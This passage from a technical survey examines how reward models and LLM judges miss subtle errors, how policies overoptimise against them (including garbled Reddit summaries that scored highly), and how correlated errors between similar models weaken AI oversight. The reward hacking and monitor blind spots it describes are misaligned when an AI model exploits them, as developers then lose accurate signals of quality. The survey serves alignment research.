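In another test, the solver wrote 256 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, and for four of the problems only one solution was correct. Heimdall identified the correct solution to one of these four. The other three required spatial reasoning, at which Heimdall's base model is weak. Three problems are little evidence, but they suggest that a judge's limits come from its base model even after extensive training in checking solutions.

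General-purpose judges also gain from repeated judgements. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which is built on Gemma 2 27B. For each prompt, the model writes weighted criteria, a critique of the responses, and a mark from 1 to 10 for each response. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for giving the best response the highest mark.

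The researchers combine judgements by adding up their scores. In one example, two programs were meant to calculate a number sequence, but only one was correct. The first judgement wrongly listed a mistake in the correct program as well as the incorrect one, and both scored 8. The next two judgements listed a mistake only in the incorrect program, which scored 5 and 7, while the correct one scored 9 and 10. The correct program therefore ranked higher, with a total of 27 to 20, despite the error in the first judgement.

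Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model to predict whether a judgement is correct from its critique and marks, and used it to discard the less credible half of the judgements. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on four reward-model benchmarks.

| Judgements per prompt | All counted | Better half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Part of the 3.1-point gain from voting over 32 judgements only makes up for the accuracy that a single judgement loses to random sampling. When the model always picked its most probable next token, one judgement scored 69.9%, 1.1 points below the vote of 32. The scalar filter added another 1.8 points, more than voting added over that single judgement.

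### A scalar model with the same backbone

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on the same Gemma backbone, using the preference data from DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning stage. The next table compares the two models' accuracy, in per cent, on PPE Correctness, a set of response pairs with verifiable answers. In the last column, DeepSeek-GRM also had a reference answer.

| Subject | Scalar | DeepSeek-GRM | 32 judgements | With reference |
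|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.8 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 98.2 |
| Mathematics | 73.2 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 97.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 56.8 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 99.8 |
| Programming | 68.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 86.6 |
| Precise instructions | 66.0 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 75.9 |
| Average | 66.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 91.6 |

The scalar model did better in every subject, and on programming the reasoning judge did no better than chance. Repeating the judgement 32 times hardly helped, which suggests most of the judge's mistakes were consistent. Liu and colleagues suspect that scalar models pick up hidden features of the responses, while a generative judge needs stronger reasoning to examine the responses thoroughly. Those features could be real signs of correctness that the scalar model can't put into words, or shortcuts that happen to work on this benchmark.

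DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0% on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, while the scalar model scored 57.9%. The paper reports averages across all four benchmarks of 69.9% for DeepSeek-GRM and 68.6% for the scalar model. However, the scalar model's scores on the separate sections of RewardBench imply that its overall average is higher, at about 70%, so the two models may be equal on average.

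The judges reason differently, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those from ThinkPRM. ThinkPRM and Heimdall started from models trained to reason at length, and they recalculate steps. DeepSeek-GRM writes a short critique, which may state that a program is correct without tracing what it does. Long reasoning seems to help most when there is something to recompute. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason at length, on 300 RewardBench samples. It scored 95.6% on the Reasoning section, compared with 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM, but 73.3% on Safety, compared with 88.0%.

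The researchers examined ten randomly chosen DeepSeek-GRM mistakes from each benchmark by hand. The model's criteria were usually sensible, but its critiques went wrong, mainly because the responses were too complex, the task required something like counting or pattern matching, or the model lacked expert knowledge. Sometimes the model gave its criteria the wrong weights, so a judge that writes down its reasons can still let a minor quality outweigh an error. In a few cases, the human annotator disagreed with the benchmark's label.

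In one of these failures, a user complains that a list of cryptocurrency prices is out of date. One response admits that it has no live data, and the other supplies new "real-time" prices. In its critique, DeepSeek-GRM credited the second response with accurate prices, although it had no way to check them. It still preferred the first response overall, which the benchmark counts as a mistake, though many readers would dispute that label.

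### Checking against a reference answer

DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on graduate-level science rose from 55.6% to 99.8% when it was given a reference answer. It could compare the response with the reference, so the task no longer required knowing the science or solving the problem. High accuracy in this setting therefore isn't evidence that a judge can find errors unaided.

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on one of its language models, compares a plain verifier with a reasoning verifier on this easier task. Both receive a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decide whether the two answers are equivalent. The plain verifier outputs only "YES" or "NO", while the other reasons first. If one answer is 2¹⁹ and the other is 524288, the plain verifier sometimes accepts the match and sometimes rejects it, while the reasoning verifier can work through the comparison before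 deciding.

On 456 cases labelled by hand, the plain verifier was 82.7% accurate and the reasoning verifier 99.3%. But ByteDance chose these cases because the plain verifier was unstable on them, so the gap is much larger than it would be on ordinary answers. On the training examples, the plain verifier scored above 98% and the reasoning verifier above 99%. The reasoning verifier also received its own training alongside other mathematical tasks, so writing out its reasoning before scoring may not account for the whole difference.

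### Larger judges with unstable rankings

Zhou and Li (2026) found in *RMGAP* that a very large generative judge didn't easily beat a small scalar model at matching a user's preferred style. It should have if generative judges make better use of their backbones. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses, which differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, the researchers wrote a prompt that it fits best and worded that prompt in three ways.

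The table shows results as percentages. Consistency is the share of cases in which a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings.

| Model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranks all four at once | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, scores each separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
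| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four at once | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |

The 235-billion-parameter judge was only as accurate as a scalar model about one-thirtieth its size, and rewording the prompt changed its rankings far more often. Consistency is a strict measure because four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, but both models were measured the same way.

These results bear only indirectly on error detection. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and programming responses were correct, so there were no planted mistakes to find. The judges that ranked all four responses output the order directly, so the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning first would have helped. It does show that the way a developer reads a judgement from a large model can cancel out the advantage of its size.

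### Written reasons that don't support the verdict

A judge model can write a convincing critique without using it to reach its verdict. Training often rewards only the final choice, so the model can pick the longer or better-formatted response and write reasons that favour it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, tested this with judges that write a list of criteria, say which response is better on each, and then choose a winner. They compared a judge before reinforcement learning, one rewarded only for choosing the right winner, and one trained with their own method, STEP-GRM. The reference criteria and judgements came from human feedback in the HelpSteer3 dataset. The table gives each measure as a percentage.

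| Training | Correct winner | Criteria that match human ones | Correct judgement on matching criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Rewarded for the winner | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

Rewarding judges only for picking the winner made their final choices more accurate but their stated reasons less accurate. The RIGHTDIFF experiment had a similar result with judges that list the differences between responses.

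STEP-GRM adds a reward for the judge's individual judgements. A separate model assesses one criterion at a time, without access to the judge's final choice, and the judge earns credit when the two agree. A judge that awards every criterion to its preferred response loses credit wherever the separate model disagrees. During training, the judge also gets guidance from reference lists of criteria. Without the reward for individual judgements, their accuracy fell to 56.5%, so that reward seems to account for most of the improvement.

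However, a language model organised the human feedback and calculated the two measures of reasoning, so those measures aren't fully independent of language models' judgements. The separate model learned from a much larger language model's evaluations, so it will tend to miss errors the larger one missed.

Khalifa and colleagues found a similar effect in mathematics. They trained one version of their verifier on 65,000 written checks with correct verdicts on the individual steps, and another on 128,000 checks that only had to reach the right final verdict. The first version was clearly better at guiding a search for solutions, despite having fewer examples.

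### Which subtle errors reasoning can reach

Reasoning helps most with errors that a judge can find by redoing a step, such as a slip in multiplication, a misapplied formula, or an answer that breaks one of the conditions in the question. The backbone must be able to do the step reliably, and the judge must have learned to redo it instead of just commenting on the response. Hard mathematics meets these requirements best, and ThinkPRM and Heimdall made their gains there.

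Reasoning can't supply a fact that the backbone never learned, although related facts can sometimes expose a false claim. Reasoning may also not help with facts that a model can recognise but not recall, like those in Davidson and colleagues' experiments. A judge that first tries to write down the right answer may write a wrong one and compare the response with that. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges search engines and code interpreters, which would provide information from outside the backbone.

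The hardest errors to catch are those that the judge repeats while checking. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, wrote out its reasoning and still accepted GPT-4o's wrong answer to the primes problem. An early mistake in a check can also affect the rest of it. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had marked one step as wrong, it became more likely to reject the steps that followed. Similarly, a judge that has accepted a false premise could approve everything correctly derived from it, and rerunning the same model would mostly produce the same conclusion.

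## What happens to undetected errors when a model is trained on the reward

The fourth premise is that the judgement a reward model inherits from pre-training remains reliable when a policy is optimised against it. Training or selecting a policy by the reward model's score removes the errors that the reward model penalises but leaves the others.

### Selection with fixed pass rates

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses: 60 correct, 30 obviously wrong and 10 subtly wrong. The reward model accepts 95% of the correct responses, 5% of the obviously wrong ones and 70% of the subtly wrong ones. That leaves 57 correct responses, 1.5 obviously wrong and 7 subtly wrong, or 65.5 in total. The share of responses that are wrong falls from 40% to 13%, but subtle errors grow from 25% to about 82% of the wrong responses. Anyone who spot-checks the accepted responses will find fewer mistakes, partly because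 there are fewer and partly because most of those left are hard to see.

Developers can repeat this by fine-tuning the policy on the accepted responses, sampling new ones and filtering them with the same reward model. Suppose the policy reproduces the mix of accepted responses exactly each time. Subtle errors pass less often than correct answers, so they become rarer relative to correct answers each round, and after ten rounds under 1% of responses are wrong.

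However, the 70% may be an average over errors that the reward model accepts at very different rates. Suppose it accepts half of the subtle errors 40% of the time and the other half every time. The result of the first round is the same, but later rounds differ. The table shows the percentage of accepted responses that are wrong.

| Rounds of filtering | All subtle errors pass 70% of the time | Half pass 40%, half pass 100% |
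|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 12.2 |

In the right-hand column, the policy improves for three rounds and then slowly gets worse, because the reward model accepts undetected errors every time but correct answers only 95% of the time. The share of responses it accepts rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was still improving.

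Reinforcement learning uses the size of the score as well. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the toy example of misweighting, a polished answer with a subtle error scored 0.3 higher than a plain correct one. If the policy starts out writing one such polished answer for every six plain correct ones, training raises the polished answer's share of the two from 14% to 18% with β = 1, and to 77% with β = 0.1. A polished correct answer would score higher still, so the damage is greatest on questions where the policy rarely produces one.

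Both calculations simplify by keeping the reward model's behaviour fixed, although Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject fewer wrong answers as the model writing them gets stronger. They also only reweight responses that the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can make kinds of response that were once very rare become common.

### Garbled summaries with high scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early case of this. The researchers trained several policies against one reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

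For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimised policy wrote a summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a plea for a change of "policy". Other summaries repeat the same misspellings, strings of question marks and pleas for help, but still give the gist of the post.

These errors are obvious to any reader, so the loss of judgement under optimisation isn't limited to subtle errors. The reward model probably didn't lack the relevant knowledge, since a language model trained on ordinary text would presumably assign "postponees" a low probability. More likely, the preference pairs contained nothing similar, so the reward model never learned to penalise it. Accuracy on ordinary text does little to predict this failure. Another 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from the same project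 scored an accurate summary higher than one with the people's roles swapped in 92.9% of cases.

The project also compared a supervised language model's probabilities with labellers' choices on pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback. The summary to which the model assigned the higher probability was the labellers' choice half the time or less, while the reward models' scores still matched the labellers' choices 62% of the time. Preference training had therefore produced a score that predicted labellers' choices better than raw probability did after moderate optimisation.

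### How true quality rises and falls

Tracking this decline with human labellers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy. They then scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

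They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the old one's over the new policy's responses. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed two simple formulas, where a and b are fitted constants:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

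Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy's own score continues to climb. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N sampling and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and in reinforcement learning the value of a hardly changed with size. To illustrate with hypothetical values for reinforcement learning, if a smaller b raises a/b from 3 to 4, the peak moves from a distance of about 7 to about 20 and roughly doubles in height. Optimisation against a larger reward model can therefore go further before the curve falls.

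More preference data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance, so whatever the larger backbones knew affected the score only after they had been trained on enough preference data. The larger models didn't clearly pass this threshold sooner, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of their other findings.

A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A stronger KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model on fresh labels at each of k stages should add b·d·log k to the final score.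 This would help with subtle errors only if the labellers notice them.

The experiment probably understates the problem, because the gold and proxy models all started from pre-trained GPT-3 models and may miss the same errors. Gao and colleagues cite correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to human judgement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

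The size of the base model doesn't reliably predict when the win rate will start to fall. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning on four base models. With Gemma 2 2B, the reward kept rising after about 10,000 steps while the win rate gradually fell. With the larger Gemma 2 9B, the decline began after 1,500 steps and the win rate eventually dropped to zero. Qwen3-4B showed no evident collapse.

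### How far preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which each response's true quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so a wider search brings ever smaller gains. The search also only helps if the preference data contains information about the candidates. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the gain in true quality is at most

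$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't bring real improvement and may make the policy worse.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M itself. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, so collecting more data of the same kind is a slow way to make a reward model safer to optimise.

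The theory leaves out judgement inherited from pre-training. In the simplified model, the data contains no information about a response that appears in no comparison, but a reward model with a pre-trained backbone can often rank such a response correctly. The fitted curves have a free starting level and slope, which could absorb this effect, so their close fit doesn't show that inheritance is unimportant. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from one fixed policy, so they couldn't produce anything like the garbled summaries, which only appear when training changes what the policy writes.

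### When the policy and the reward model share a backbone

The errors a policy makes and the errors its reward model misses often have a common source. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that developers typically initialise the reward model from the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also the policy's starting point, so both can inherit the same errors.

Equally accurate judges can accept very different shares of a policy's errors, depending on how much their own errors overlap with the policy's. Suppose a judge answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and accepts the policy's answer when it matches the judge's own. If the judge's errors are independent of the policy's, it accepts about 7% of the policy's errors (its 20% error rate divided evenly among three wrong options). If it fails on half of the questions that the policy gets wrong, and picks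 the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30%. If it is the same model as the policy and always gives the same answers, it accepts all of them.

The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to agreement, and a shared architecture added about 8.

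More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. Part of the agreement arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make strong models seem to share errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the overlap more carefully. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on about 81% of questions by chance, so simple agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Their measure corrects for this:

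$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each gives to every option. The expected agreement, c_exp, is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means they agree completely.

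Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The questions also had multiple-choice versions, which gave each model's true accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Because similar models may also be better models, the study controlled for accuracy, and the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 10 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version.

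In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Together with the results on judging, this suggests that shared blind spots could account for more of the errors AI judges miss as models improve.

Forecasting gives a similar but weaker result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation must come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

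### What a direct test would require

These studies compare models that answer questions or judge answers. They don't train a policy against reward models with different backbones, so they can't show how much a shared backbone adds to the errors left after training. A direct test would take policies built on two different backbones and train each against two reward models, one per backbone, both trained on the same preference data. If shared blind spots matter, each policy should keep more errors when its reward model has the same backbone, even if the two reward models are equally accurate on ordinary test pairs.

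Goel and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They explain that causation is hard to establish because researchers would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

Their experiment closest to policy training used weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong student learns from a weak supervisor's labels. It covered 12 student-supervisor pairs on 15 tasks. Students gained more when their errors were less like their supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). Students also avoided many of their supervisors' mistakes. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, students trained on the supervisor's labels were right 72% of the time. This is encouraging, but the students learned from a fixed set of labels, so they could not search for responses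 that the supervisor would wrongly accept.

### Combining many verifiers

A majority vote among several reward models often does less than hoped to correct one model's blind spots, because voting favours mistakes that the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

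Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, get much better results by weighting some verifiers more than others. Their method, Weaver, combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges. It turns their scores into votes for or against each response, discards the poorest verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. Weaver needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often responses are right. It then calculates the probability that each response is correct and picks the most probable one.

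The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each method selected from 100 responses by Llama 3.3 70B. The average covers four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, including the graduate-level science questions in the right-hand column.

| Method | Average | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| First response, no selection | 68.4 | 42.9 |
| Majority vote over answers | 72.2 | 47.4 |
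| One leading reward model | 72.7 | 49.7 |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1 | 41.3 |
| Weaver | 87.7 | 72.1 |
| Perfect selection | 91.9 | 81.0 |

An unweighted average of the verifiers' scores barely improved on taking the first response, while Weaver closed almost four-fifths of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. The verifiers' scores evidently contained a lot of useful information that was lost when using a single reward model or an unweighted average. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute.

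Weaver's calculation assumes that verifiers err independently, given whether a response is correct. That assumption fails when verifiers share blind spots. If ten verifiers accept the same misconception, their agreement looks like evidence that all ten are accurate, and the method may give them more weight. The researchers found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, and they attribute this to correlated biases on hard examples.

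The experiment also tests selection from a fixed policy. A policy trained against the combined score could learn to write responses that most verifiers wrongly accept. Eisenstein and colleagues, who combined reward models during training, concluded that these ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

### Random noise and systematic errors

Whether training can tolerate a reward that is often wrong depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a correct answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, but the reward flips at random 40% of the time. Correct answers then earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4. The difference is a fifth of what it should be, so learning needs more samples, but the reward still favors correct answers on average. In general, a flip rate of q multiplies the expected difference by 1 − 2q, which is positive when q is below one half.

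Two reward models can have the same 90% accuracy on a test set but train the policy differently. For example, one might make random mistakes 10% of the time on every prompt, while the other is always right on 90% of prompts and always prefers a particular false answer on the other 10%. With enough training, the first would teach the policy the right answer everywhere, but the second would teach it the false answer on a tenth of prompts. If the second model instead gave the true and false answers equal scores on those prompts, it would not push the policy toward either, and the policy would keep its original mix of the two.

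A scalar reward model doesn't draw fresh noise each time, but its mistakes can still be close to random from one response to the next. Gao and colleagues analyse this case by writing the proxy score as the true score X plus independent noise Z. If both follow normal distributions, selecting responses with high proxy scores improves true quality by only a fraction of the gain in the proxy score:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

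With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise inflates the proxy's score but can't make the policy worse as that score rises. The decline in the gold score must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to the proxy's errors on responses outside the training distribution, such as a preference for longer answers that persists after extra length has stopped helping.

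Aouad and colleagues tested noise in the preference labels used to train the reward model, not noise in the rewards a policy receives. With 33.6% of the labels flipped, their scaling rule still fit, though slightly less closely. They chose each label at random, with probabilities based on the gap between the two gold scores, so most flips fell on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label does the least harm. Human mistakes about subtle errors may follow a different pattern. If most labellers prefer a confident false statement to a cautious true one, collecting more of their labels will reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.
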